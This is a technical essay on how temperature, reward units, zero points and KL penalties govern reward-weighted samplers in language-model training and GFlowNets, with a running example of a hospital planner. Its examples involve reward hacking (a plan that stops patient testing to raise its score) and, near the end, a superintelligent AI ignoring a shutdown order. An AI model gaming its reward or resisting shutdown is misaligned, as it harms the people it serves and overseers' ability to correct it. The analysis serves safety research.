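With an entropy target, multiplying the reward by ten eventually multiplies the temperature by ten, so the ideal policy stays the same. Someone still has to choose the target. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a study of underwater vehicle control, uses a rule from Haarnoja and colleagues that sets the target to minus the number of action dimensions, in this case −18. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.

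Automatic tuning is now a normal part of these methods. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes it as a key advance and proposes constraining the entropy of a whole trajectory. A fixed KL budget is a similar idea for systems that start from a pretrained model.

### Collapse under a KL penalty

Language-model developers often use weak KL penalties, which correspond to large values of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training would then produce a model with little variety. Mode collapse means that a model gives only one or a few kinds of answer when many others are about as good. Their argument uses the log odds between two outputs under the ideal sampler:

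log [p(x₁)/p(x₂)] = log [b(x₁)/b(x₂)] + β·[u(x₁) − u(x₂)]

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the original model and their rewards differ by 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used KL coefficient, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. The higher-reward answer is then e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

When two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero, so their odds are the same as in the original model for any value of β. If the original model writes a standard proof a thousand times as often as an unusual one, and both are correct, the ideal sampler does too, however weak the KL penalty is.

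If the higher-reward answer is less likely under the original model, β determines which answer is more common in the samples. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave two groups of outputs rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the lower-reward group was about 6.7 times as likely under the original model. According to the formula, the two groups are equally common at β = ln 6.7/0.25 ≈ 7.6. In the simulation, the higher-reward group became more common somewhere between β = 6.7 and β = 10. If the rewards had been 75 and 100, the groups would have been equally common at β ≈ 0.076.

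Penalizing KL(b‖p) instead of KL(p‖b) gives a different sampler, but it still depends on the units of reward. The optimum becomes p(x) = λ·b(x)/(Λ − u(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying u by ten changes p unless λ is also multiplied by ten. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that both penalties tend to specify concentrated distributions under common settings.

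Rewards learned from people's preferences are unusual because their scale has a meaning. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the difference between two rewards is the log odds that a person prefers the first answer. If 80% of people prefer the first answer and the original model is equally likely to give either, a sampler with β = 1 gives the first answer 80% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically choose KL coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, which are β values between 10 and 100. At β = 10, odds of four to one become about a million to one, so the sampler gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

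Slocum and colleagues propose controlling the new model's entropy separately from how strongly it is pulled toward the original model. Setting β = 1 then reproduces people's preferences, weighted by the original model. In their experiments, a value between 1 and the usual ones worked best, because quality fell when outputs became too random. Some of the disagreement among raters is probably error, and a β above 1 partly filters it out. So even with a meaningful reward scale, the best β depends on whether developers want to represent disagreement or remove it.

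### Why trained models collapse further

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2. It received a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across several KL coefficients and random seeds, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one of the ordinary runs. In most runs that number was 1, which the original model was more likely to write.

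This is clear evidence of collapse, but the log-odds formula explains only part of it. Both numbers received the same reward, so the ideal sampler would have kept the original odds between them. If training made one of them disappear, the optimum can't be the only cause.

One explanation, from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the model can't represent the ideal sampler exactly. Keeping every valid output in its original proportion requires coordinated changes to the model's choices at every word. Always writing the same valid output is much easier, and a weak KL penalty pushes the model toward that solution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. In that account, the KL penalty only counteracts the pressure to collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully.

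A simpler experiment suggests that the difficulty of training matters. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tested a policy with only 100 possible actions and two separate groups of rewarded ones. GRPO kept both groups at every positive KL penalty tested, as the formula predicts. A self-distillation method, which trains the model to imitate the outputs it gives after seeing a correct answer, collapsed onto one group at every penalty. That method's optimum can favor answers that resemble the model's usual ones, so the training signal matters as well as β.

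*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* is more optimistic about penalties because the ideal sampler gives every action a nonzero probability. That is true, but an action with probability 10⁻⁴³ will almost never be sampled, so it adds no useful variety to the answers. If 10⁻⁴³ is the total probability of everything except the exploit, the hospital will almost certainly get the exploit.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy changes the reward of every output whose reward is above a chosen threshold. They give the less likely of these outputs a bonus that exactly offsets their lower probability under the original model, so the ideal sampler makes all of them equally likely at any β. In the task with two numbers, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, the method scored higher than two standard algorithms on a reward model not used in training. In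 drug discovery, it found somewhat more high-scoring molecules than the baseline.

This remedy would help the hospital if its threshold were a score of 1. The exploit would then have no advantage over the 99 good plans, and at β = 10 the sampler would choose a good plan about 99% of the time and the exploit about 1%. But the bonus also removes any protection that comes from exploits being rare in the base distribution. Even if the original model almost never proposed stopping the testing, the remedy would make that plan as likely as each good one.

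### When β changes by itself

The effective β can change even when the developers don't change their settings, for example when episodes get longer. Suppose the hospital scores its plans every month and adds up the scores for a year. Monthly scores of 0, 1 and 10 become 0, 12 and 120, so a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 1.2 on the monthly scores. The exploit's probability rises from 0.27% to 99%. Averaging the monthly scores would avoid this.

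The increase happens because each plan lasts all year. If the hospital chose again every month, and one month's choice had no effect on the next, the odds in each month would stay the same.

Soft actor-critic also adds up rewards over time, giving later ones less weight. Haarnoja and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a permanent advantage of 0.1 per step is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in total. Raising the factor to 0.999 would make it worth 100. Even adding a constant to the reward at every step can matter, because longer episodes collect it more often.

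Standardizing rewards also changes the effective β, because dividing rewards by a standard deviation s has the same effect as dividing β by s. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, s is 0.5 and a correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one after standardization. At β = 1, that gap multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4. If 15 are correct, s is 0.24 and the gap is 4.1 points, which multiplies the odds by 62.

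The standard deviation also changes as the model learns. The model may go from answering a question correctly half the time to almost always getting it right, which raises the effective β for that question. *FlowRL*'s β of 15 therefore didn't correspond to one fixed temperature for the original rewards.

Some developers use no explicit KL penalty. The optimal policy then maximizes reward, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that training starts from the original model and rarely runs to convergence, so the trained model usually stays close to the original. The learning rate and the number of training steps then help determine how selective the model becomes.

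Repeated rounds of training can raise the effective β without limit. Suppose developers train a model with a KL penalty, then use the result as the reference for another round with the same reward and penalty. The first round gives p₁(x) ∝ b(x)·exp(β·u(x)). The second gives p₂(x) ∝ p₁(x)·exp(β·u(x)), which is proportional to b(x)·exp(2β·u(x)). After m rounds, the inverse temperature relative to the original model is m·β, even though each round used β.

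Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured this accumulation in Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model. In one task the model chose which of eight safety tests to run next, and in the other, which of twelve checks on a physics problem. With so few options, they could estimate the probability of each by sampling the model thousands of times. They inferred the change in β between rounds by comparing the change in these probabilities with the change in average reward.

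Their main experiments used a β of 2.67 in each of eight rounds, which should have added up to 21.3. The measured totals were about 7.0 for the safety tests and 6.2 for the physics checks. Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall to rounds that ended before training reached its optimum. In further runs on the safety tests, β values of 0.67 or less per round added up almost as the formula predicts.

Small steps may therefore accumulate more completely than large ones. If the hospital's developers ran ten rounds at β = 0.1 and each round reached its optimum, the chance that the system would stop testing patients would be 0.27% after the first round, 12% after the fifth and 95% after the tenth.

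## Proportional sampling: the zero point and the exponent act as temperature

Adding a constant to every reward changes the probabilities in proportional sampling, but changing the units of reward does not. The opposite is true of exponential sampling.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A proportional sampler draws an output x with probability b(x)·r(x)/m, where m is the average reward under the base distribution b. Multiplying every reward by a also multiplies m by a, so the two factors cancel. If we instead add a constant c to every reward, the average becomes m + c and the probability of x becomes

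b(x)·[r(x) + c]/(m + c) = [m/(m + c)]·[b(x)·r(x)/m] + [c/(m + c)]·b(x)

The right-hand side is a mixture of two samplers. With probability m/(m + c) we draw from the old proportional sampler, and with probability c/(m + c) we draw from the base distribution and ignore the reward. So c behaves like a temperature, and increasing it moves the sampler closer to the base distribution.

Of the hospital's thousand plans, 99 good ones score 1 point each, an exploit scores 10, and the rest score 0, so the total is 109 and m is 0.109. The proportional sampler picks the exploit 10/109 = 9.2% of the time and a good plan 90.8% of the time. If the hospital adds one point to every score, the total rises to 1,109 and the exploit's share falls to 11/1,109 = 1.0%. But about 90% of the sampler's draws are now uniformly random, so the good plans' share also falls, to 18%.

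No exponential sampler could raise the good plans' share above 13.6%. The proportional sampler reaches 90.8% because the 900 plans that change nothing score exactly zero, so it never samples them. This advantage depends entirely on where the hospital sets the zero point of its reward scale.

A fixed offset also makes the sampling probabilities depend on the reward's units again. Suppose the sampler's code always adds 1 to keep rewards positive. With scores of 0, 1 and 10, the exploit's probability is 1.0%. Multiplying the scores by 100, to 0, 100 and 1,000, raises it to 8.4%, because the added 1 is now tiny compared with the scores.

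### Why a utility function has no proportional sampler

A proportional sampler needs ratios between rewards, but a utility function doesn't define meaningful ratios. The utility functions u and u + c describe the same preferences but produce different proportional samplers. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is numerically twice 10 degrees, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Utilities can also be negative, which could give some outcomes negative probabilities.

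One possible fix is to give the worst available outcome a reward of zero, but then the sampling probabilities depend on which bad outcomes are on the list. Suppose someone at the hospital suggests a plan that would spread infections and scores −10. Setting its reward to zero means adding ten points to every score. The new plan will never be selected, but adding it cuts the exploit's probability from 9.2% to 0.2% and the good plans' from 91% to 11%.

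Some rewards have a natural zero, such as money earned, or a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Even then, the ratios between rewards may depend on how we measure the outcome. For example, we could rate circular solar panels by diameter or by area. Both measures have the same zero and rank the panels in the same order, but doubling the diameter quadruples the area.

### The exponent as an inverse temperature

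Switching from diameter to area squares the ratios between rewards. Designers can also change these ratios deliberately by raising the reward to a power β, where β = 1 gives ordinary proportional sampling. Since r^β = exp(β·log r), sampling in proportion to r^β is exponential sampling with log r as the reward and β as the inverse temperature.

The exploit's probability depends on both the exponent and the constant that the hospital adds before applying it:

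| Points added to every score | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

A higher exponent can offset a larger constant, but not perfectly. Adding one point to each score and squaring the result gives the exploit about the same probability as the original scores do, but reduces the good plans' share from 91% to 28%.

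Exponential sampling is the limit of this trade-off. Suppose we add a large constant c to every reward and use an exponent of β·c. Dividing every shifted reward by c doesn't change the sampling probabilities, so we can write the weights as b(x)·(1 + r(x)/c)^(β·c), which approach b(x)·exp(β·r(x)) as c grows. With c = 1,000 and β = 1, a reward of 10 multiplies b(x) by about 20,960, close to the limit of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026.

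### How a GFlowNet samples in proportion to reward

A computer can calculate every weight when there are only a thousand plans, but there are far too many molecules to list. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced GFlowNets to solve this problem. At each step, a GFlowNet either adds a part, such as a molecular fragment, or stops.

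Suppose a molecule can contain fragment A, fragment B or both, and these three molecules have rewards of 1, 2 and 3. A proportional sampler should produce them with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This is difficult because the sampler can build the combined molecule in two ways, starting with either A or B.

Choosing each action in proportion to the total reward of everything it could lead to favors objects that can be built in more ways. Starting with A could lead to rewards of 1 and 3, for a total of 4, and starting with B could lead to rewards of 2 and 3, for a total of 5. Both totals include the combined molecule's reward of 3, so it comes up two thirds of the time instead of half. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues prove that this method multiplies each object's weight by the number of ways to build it. Large molecules become far too common because they have many possible construction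 orders.

A GFlowNet instead treats reward as a quantity that flows from the starting point to the finished objects. Under the flow-matching condition, the flow into each partial object equals the flow out of it, and the flow out of each finished object equals its reward. In the example, six units enter at the start, and one solution sends three to A and three to B. At A, one unit leaves as a finished molecule and two continue to the combined molecule. At B, two units leave and one continues. The combined molecule receives 2 + 1 = 3 units, which equals its reward.

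The sampler then chooses each action in proportion to its flow. It starts with A half the time and then adds B in two thirds of those cases. It starts with B the other half of the time and then adds A in one third of those cases. The combined molecule's probability is therefore ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓ = ½, as it should be.

The general proof uses induction from the starting point to show that the probability of reaching any partial object equals its flow divided by the total flow. This holds at the starting point, where the probability is 1 and the flow is the total flow. If it holds for everything that leads directly to an object, adding up the incoming flows shows that it holds for that object too. A finished object x has flow equal to its reward R(x), so it appears with probability R(x) divided by the sum of all rewards. In the notation used so far, the base distribution is uniform over distinct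 finished objects, however many ways there are to build each one.

A neural network predicts the logarithm of each flow, and training penalizes the squared difference between the logarithms of the total flows into and out of each state. The network is guaranteed to sample in proportion to reward only if training reaches the global minimum of this penalty. If the reward is a prior times a likelihood, a GFlowNet with an exponent of one samples from the Bayesian posterior. If the reward is a docking score, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein, the user has to choose the exponent.

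### Exponents in molecule design

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues first tested their method, the GFlowNet, on a four-dimensional grid of 4,096 cells, with high rewards near the 16 corners. Every cell also received a small constant reward of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. They lowered this constant to make the corners harder to find, since the cells between them then had less reward. By the mixing formula, lowering the constant also changes the target distribution. At 0.1, well over half of the ideal sampler's draws come from the uniform distribution, and at 0.001 only a few percent do. The GFlowNet matched the target well at all three settings. A Markov chain sampler, which makes small random changes to its current cell and sometimes rejects them, needed far more samples as the constant shrank.

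In the molecule experiments, a neural network predicted how strongly each molecule would bind to a particular protein. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues rescaled the docking scores behind these predictions so that most fell between 0 and 10, because a GFlowNet needs positive rewards. This also fixed the zero point, so a molecule with a score of 8 has twice the weight of one with a score of 4. If they had shifted the same scores to between 10 and 20, the ratio would have been 18 to 14, or about 1.3.

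Raising the exponent from 1 to 4 shifted the samples toward higher scores, as the theory predicts. At an exponent of 4, a score of 8 has 16 times the weight of a score of 4. The paper presents the exponent as a design choice that controls how selective the generator is.

The GFlowNet also found more varied molecules than the alternatives. The average similarity among its best 1,000 molecules, where 1 means identical, was 0.44, compared with 0.62 for the reward-maximizing method PPO and 0.59 for MARS, a Markov chain method. It found more than 1,500 distinct molecular frameworks with scores above 8, while MARS found fewer than 100. MARS can aim at the same distribution, so part of the GFlowNet's advantage came from searching faster. These comparisons don't show how the exponent affects diversity.

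Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, trained a single network that takes the exponent β as an input and learns to sample with probability proportional to R(x)^β. Earlier networks of this kind had been unstable because different exponents require very different outputs from the same network. Kim and colleagues added a small component that uses β to directly adjust how sharply the network concentrates probability on its most likely actions.

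In one stability test, they trained on exponents between 10 and 50 and measured the error at 5,000. An object with 1% more reward than another is about 1.1 times as likely to be sampled at an exponent of 10 and 1.6 times as likely at 50. At 5,000 it is about 4 × 10²¹ times as likely, so sampling is maximization for most purposes. The new design remained stable at 5,000, while an ordinary GFlowNet trained directly at that exponent was extremely unstable.

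When Kim and colleagues trained a network on a fixed dataset and then sampled at a high β, it produced molecules and genetic sequences with higher rewards than the dataset contained. Networks trained only at one high β did worse. A higher β always raises the ideal sampler's average reward, but it can make the network harder to train.

They also counted the separate high-reward peaks each method found in four tasks, two on small molecules, one on DNA and one on RNA. Their method found the most in all four. In a further comparison, it beat every GFlowNet they had trained at a fixed exponent. On one of the molecule tasks, gradually raising β during the search worked better than choosing it at random throughout, while lowering it made the search start fast and then slow down. Low exponents help find new regions and high ones help exploit them, so the best exponent for discovery changes during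 the search.

### FlowRL and GFlowRL

For language models, "sampling in proportion to reward" usually means exponential sampling, as in *FlowRL*'s target b(y)·exp(β·r̂(y)), where y is an answer and r̂ is its standardized reward. Zhu and colleagues tested four values of β to support their choice of 15. *GFlowRL* uses the same form of target but does not standardize the reward, so a correct answer has the same advantage on every question. It uses β = 8, which gave the highest accuracy of the five values tested.

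| β | Average accuracy, FlowRL | Average accuracy, GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 37.9% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| 8 | – | 38.2% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.7% |
| 15 | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| 30 | 35.1% | – |

Both columns are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters. The β values for the two methods aren't comparable, because only FlowRL divides the reward by its standard deviation. The GFlowRL runs in this table lasted only 100 training steps, and the differences between them are small and irregular. Accuracy on mathematics problems is a reasonable basis for choosing β, but a β chosen this way may not suit a reward that the model can exploit.

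The stated β also isn't the one that the training formula implies. Log probabilities of long answers are large, because each token (a word or part of a word) contributes to the total. To keep training stable, both methods divide the log density ratio by the answer's length L. At the ideal solution,

(1/L)·log[p(y)/b(y)] = β·r(y) − log Z

where p is the trained model's distribution and log Z is a constant for each prompt. Multiplying both sides by L shows that the reward's real multiplier is L·β. *GFlowRL* derives this result for answers of equal length, and treats the distortion from unequal lengths as limited. If every answer has 1,000 tokens, a β of 8 becomes an inverse temperature of 8,000. A model that reached this target would practically never give a wrong answer when it could give a correct one. Since FlowRL normalizes by length in the same way, its β of 15 would become 15,000.

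This may explain why changing β from 1 to 15 made little difference. Even β = 1 would correspond to an inverse temperature of 1,000, so training probably ended long before the model reached any of these targets. Details of the training procedure mattered more. Removing the limit on how far unusual answers could push each update lowered GFlowRL's accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, while accuracy differed by at most 1.8 points across the values of β in the table.

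A direct test also suggests that FlowRL's results don't depend on matching its target closely. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate log Z. When *GFlowRL* replaced those estimates with random numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the original method. GFlowRL therefore removes the extra network and estimates log Z from the sampled answers.

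Both methods performed well on programming and mathematics. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, Zhu and colleagues reported a rating of 1,549 for FlowRL with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,403 for PPO and 1,314 for GRPO. GFlowRL reached 1,646. In full-length mathematics runs with a model of that size, GFlowRL averaged 40.9%, about five points more than FlowRL. With a 235-billion-parameter model, FlowRL failed to converge, while GFlowRL scored 83.4%, compared with 82.4% for GRPO.

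Another language model rated the variety of each method's solutions from 1 to 5. GFlowRL scored 3.9, FlowRL 2.6, GRPO 1.2 and PPO 1.15. The gain in variety from GFlowRL and FlowRL is large, but we can't attribute it to a particular temperature because neither method seems to reach its stated target.

### Inverse probability scaling

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that comes closer to literal proportional sampling. It divides each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. The target distribution is p(i) = r(i)/Σr, where r(i) is the reward of outcome i and Σr is the total over all outcomes. The base distribution is therefore uniform over outcomes, and rewards can't be negative.

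Ordinary training updates an outcome more often when the model produces it more often, so a small lead tends to grow. Dividing by the probability cancels this effect. In a simplified model of training with one adjustable score for each outcome, the score of outcome i changes at the rate r(i) − p(i)·Σr. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 3, and the model gives the better one 90% of the time. The better answer's score changes at a rate of 3 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6, and the other's at 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.6. Training therefore reduces the better answer's probability until it reaches 75%, where both rates are zero. The paper proves that this simplified process always converges to the proportional target.

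A real model has to estimate the probabilities. The method counts how often each outcome appears in a group of samples and raises any frequency below a chosen floor to that floor. The best setting on one task used groups of 16 samples and a floor of 0.2. The method therefore multiplied the reward of every outcome that appeared three times or fewer by five, and no longer corrected for differences in frequency among those outcomes.

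The main language-model test used puzzles with many valid answers, such as finding every causal diagram consistent with some observations. The new method recovered 44% of the valid answers on the causal puzzles, compared with 16% for GRPO and 13% for FlowRL. When reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, it recovered 90%, compared with 32% for GRPO and 27% for FlowRL. But every valid answer had a reward of 1 and every invalid answer had a reward of 0. Raising these rewards to any positive power leaves them unchanged, so the test shows that the method prevents collapse but not that an exponent of 1 is better than other positive exponents.

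A grid test with unequal rewards measured proportionality more directly. The new method's error was about a ninth of GRPO's in two dimensions, but only about 30% smaller than GRPO's in four.

In drug discovery, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reported 1,580 distinct molecules with rewards above 0.85 on one task, compared with 418 for an established method. The reward was the geometric mean of four scores between 0 and 1: predicted binding, similarity to known drugs, a limit on certain chemical groups, and whether a chemist could make the molecule. The paper's method has no separate setting for the exponent, but the reward contains one, because a geometric mean of four scores is their product raised to the power 1/4. Using the product itself would have ranked the molecules the same way but made the exponent of the proportional target four times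 as high.

Adding a KL penalty, as the paper did in the puzzle experiments, makes the units of reward matter again. The resulting distribution lies between the proportional target and the original model. Larger rewards move it toward the proportional target unless the penalty's coefficient grows with them.

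## Which safety claims survive rescaling

A safety claim about a reward sampler survives rescaling if it stays true when we replace the reward u with a·u + c, for any a > 0 and any c, and change nothing else. For a proportional sampler, c must also keep every reward nonnegative. The new rewards express the same preferences as the old ones, so a claim that does not survive depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the hospital's choice of units.

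A claim that fails the rescaling test may still be true of a particular system, but it is incomplete unless it states both the temperature and the reward scale. The test doesn't apply to rewards whose scale has a meaning, such as the log-likelihood in a Bayesian posterior.

### Claims that hold at every temperature

If two outputs differ in reward by d, an exponential sampler multiplies their odds under the base distribution by exp(β·d). This factor is always positive, so at any finite β, every output that the base distribution can produce keeps some probability. The factor is more than 1 when d is positive and exactly 1 when d is zero, so the sampler shifts the odds toward the output with the higher reward and leaves the odds between outputs with equal rewards unchanged. These properties survive rescaling because it changes the size of β·d but never its sign.

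A proportional sampler guarantees less, because it never draws an output with zero reward.

These guarantees are very weak. The hospital's exploit scores 10 and a good plan scores 1, so d is 9. The exploit is about 2.5 times as likely as any one good plan at β = 0.1, about 8,100 times as likely at β = 1, and about 10³⁹ times as likely at β = 10, yet every plan keeps some probability in all three cases.

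At a low enough temperature, a sampler earns almost as much reward on average as a maximizer. Pitis bounds the difference, and for a single choice among N options with a uniform base distribution, the bound is ln N/β. The exponential sampler maximizes the average reward plus 1/β times the entropy. Always choosing the best option has zero entropy, so its total is the maximum reward. The sampler's total must be at least as high, and its entropy is at most ln N, so its average reward can't be more than ln N/β below the maximum. With a thousand plans, ln N is about 6.9, so at β = 100 the average proxy reward is within 0.07 points of the exploit's 10.

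Harmful options also keep nonzero probability, so nonzero probability alone doesn't make a system safe. Pitis describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe one earns 10 points and halves the value of everything that follows, while the risky one loses 25 points and doubles it. A maximizer always chooses the safe action, for a total value of 20. An exponential sampler sometimes chooses the risky action, and below β ≈ 0.38 the equation for the agent's value, which includes an entropy bonus, has no finite solution. Multiplying every reward by ten lowers this threshold to about 0.038. The problem disappears if the distant future stops mattering under every policy.

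The guarantee for equal rewards is more useful, but it applies only to exact ties and only to the ideal sampler. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, simple models learned to produce valid outputs under a KL penalty with β = 50. The ideal sampler would have kept the valid outputs in almost their original proportions. After training, 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but restoring those proportions would have required moving 70% of the probability to other outputs. For the best model of the same kind, the figure would have been only 36%.

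The original odds may not be worth keeping anyway. In another of Pitis's examples, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. With a uniform base distribution, the paraphrases together get 91% of the probability.

### Bounds that hold once a unit-free quantity is fixed

We can get stronger guarantees by limiting the density ratio, p(x)/b(x). For an exponential sampler, it is

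p(x)/b(x) = exp(β·u(x)) / E_b[exp(β·u)]

where E_b is the average under the base distribution. The exponential curve bends upward, so the average of exp(β·u) is at least exp(β·ū), where ū is the mean reward under b. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The numerator is at most exp(β·u_max), so

p(x)/b(x) ≤ exp(β·(u_max − ū))

For a proportional sampler, the density ratio is exactly r(x)/m, where m is the mean reward under b, so

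p(x)/b(x) ≤ r_max/m

Let K be either of these limits and let B be any set of outputs that we would call bad. The sampler's probability of B is the sum of b(x) times the density ratio over the outputs in B. No density ratio exceeds K, so

P_p(B) ≤ K·P_b(B)

The bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which outputs are bad. Suppose 5 of the hospital's 1,000 plans would leak patients' records and nobody has noticed. If K is 2.7, the sampler picks one of those plans at most 1.35% of the time, whatever they score.

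For the exploit, P_b(B) is 0.1%. The maximum score is 10 and the mean is 0.109, which gives these bounds:

| Sampler | K | Bound on the exploit | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 2.69 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 141 | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 19,752 | Over 100%, so no use | 95.0% |
| Proportional | 91.7 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Proportional, one point added to every score | 9.9 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

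If the hospital multiplies its scores by ten and leaves β at 0.1, K rises from 2.7 to almost 20,000. A promise to sample at β = 0.1 therefore guarantees nothing by itself. A promise that no output will become more than 2.7 times as likely means the same thing in any units, although the developers have to adjust β to keep that promise when the units change. For a proportional sampler, K doesn't depend on the units, but the developers have to keep the zero point fixed.

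The bound limits good outputs as much as bad ones. With K at 2.7, good plans can make up at most about 27% of the draws, because they are only 9.9% of the base distribution. The bound also requires a known maximum reward. If an unforeseen output could score 1,000, K at β = 0.1 would be around 10⁴³. This is one reason to limit selection by rank when rewards have heavy tails. And if the base distribution often produces harmful outputs, a small K still allows many of them.

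### Claims that leave out the temperature

The claim that "sampling exploits the reward less than maximizing does" fails the test, because rescaling the reward can change how often a sampler chooses the hospital's exploit from 0.27% of the time to 99.99%.

A sampler can even be less safe than a maximizer. If the hospital finds one more plan, an honest one that scores 11, the maximizer chooses it every time, while an exponential sampler at β = 1 still stops the testing 27% of the time.

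*GFlowNets with Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that its GFlowNet is very robust to noise. It compared the GFlowNet with four reinforcement-learning methods on a task where one of the human labels was wrong. The GFlowNet still found correct answers, whereas the other methods tended to focus on wherever the reward was largest. The conclusion may be true at the exponent the paper used, but the effect of a wrong label depends on the exponent. If the hospital's score of 10 were a labeling error, a proportional sampler would choose the mislabeled plan 9.2% of the time at an exponent of 1 and 99% of the time at an exponent of 4. Part of the difference between the methods may also come from the temperature, because one of the four rivals was a version of soft actor-critic, whose ideal policy is an exponential sampler.

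Claims about variety have the same gap. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (2024) fine-tuned image generators with a reward-matching method. The paper calls β the temperature, although it acts as an inverse temperature. Raising β made training converge faster, but the images became less varied and the model moved further from the original.

A stated KL coefficient isn't enough for a claim to carry over to a new task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained the same small language model on different tasks with a coefficient of 0.3, which is a β of about 3.3. On PantryPlan, the model kept its original variety, and at least one of its eight attempts was correct 82.5% of the time. On MathIR, that figure was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions found earlier in training.

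The starting model may explain much of this. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a β of 3.3 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. A model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 97%, but one that starts at 1% rises only to 22%.

### The comparison with reward matching

Bengio and colleagues compare Bayesian inference with reward matching. On the most favorable reading, their comparison is only about covering all the equally good candidates. On this reading it survives rescaling, because candidates with equal rewards keep their base odds relative to each other at every temperature.

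Exact ties are rare, though. Suppose two theories have equal priors. One predicts no harm from a proposed action, and the other gives the action a 90% chance of causing harm. If the first theory fits the data better by 0.1 nats of log-likelihood, the second has a posterior probability of 47.5%, so the estimated chance of harm is 43%.

Now suppose 0.1 is a difference in reward instead. An exponential sampler that drew theories at β = 1 would also give a 43% chance of harm. At β = 10 the estimate would be 24%, and at β = 100 it would be 0.004%. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm would allow this one at β = 100. The posterior has to use β = 1, but with a bare reward there is no reason to prefer any of these values.

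Near ties matter because Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to reject an action that is dangerous under only some interpretations of a safety rule, provided those interpretations are plausible enough. "Plausible enough" has a clear meaning for probabilities, but for scores it has one only after somebody chooses a temperature. The Scientist AI relies on the posterior, so this is no objection to it, but we can't infer from the comparison that a reward-matching agent would be similarly cautious.

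For language models, matching and maximizing reward also differ less than they sound. With the same reference model, rewards and β, reward maximization with a KL penalty has the same ideal sampler as *FlowRL*, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a fundamental shift from reward maximization to matching the distribution of rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues write on their project page, "It's all just distribution matching." Any remaining difference has to come from how well each method trains the model.

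### Replacing argmax with softmax

Alignment researchers have debated on an online forum what would change if an AI chose its plans by softmax (exponential sampling) instead of argmax (taking the option with the highest value). The debate began with a common worry that competition pushes developers toward argmax, which magnifies any slight flaw in the utility function.

One participant thought the worry was misplaced because argmax is useful only in toy problems. Estimates of the far future are extremely uncertain, so an AI that picks the option with the highest estimate is mostly selecting for noise. On this view, handling the uncertainty correctly leads to something more like softmax.

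A second participant asked which standard arguments would then fail. Suppose people order a superintelligent AI with a flawed utility function to shut down. If the AI estimates that staying on has vastly greater expected utility, softmax gives that option a probability near 1, so the AI almost certainly ignores the order, as it would under argmax.

The first participant replied that this example assumes the designers have already failed. They also argued that uncertainty compounds over long plans, so plans converge on empowerment (roughly, the ability to influence what happens later) whatever the utility function. The effects of small flaws in the utility function would then fade instead of growing. The second participant still didn't see why the original worry wouldn't apply to softmax too.

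The shutdown objection needs revising to pass the rescaling test, because a utility gap can be vast only relative to the temperature. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is 1, the odds in favor of staying on are at most e to 1, so the AI shuts down at least 27% of the time.

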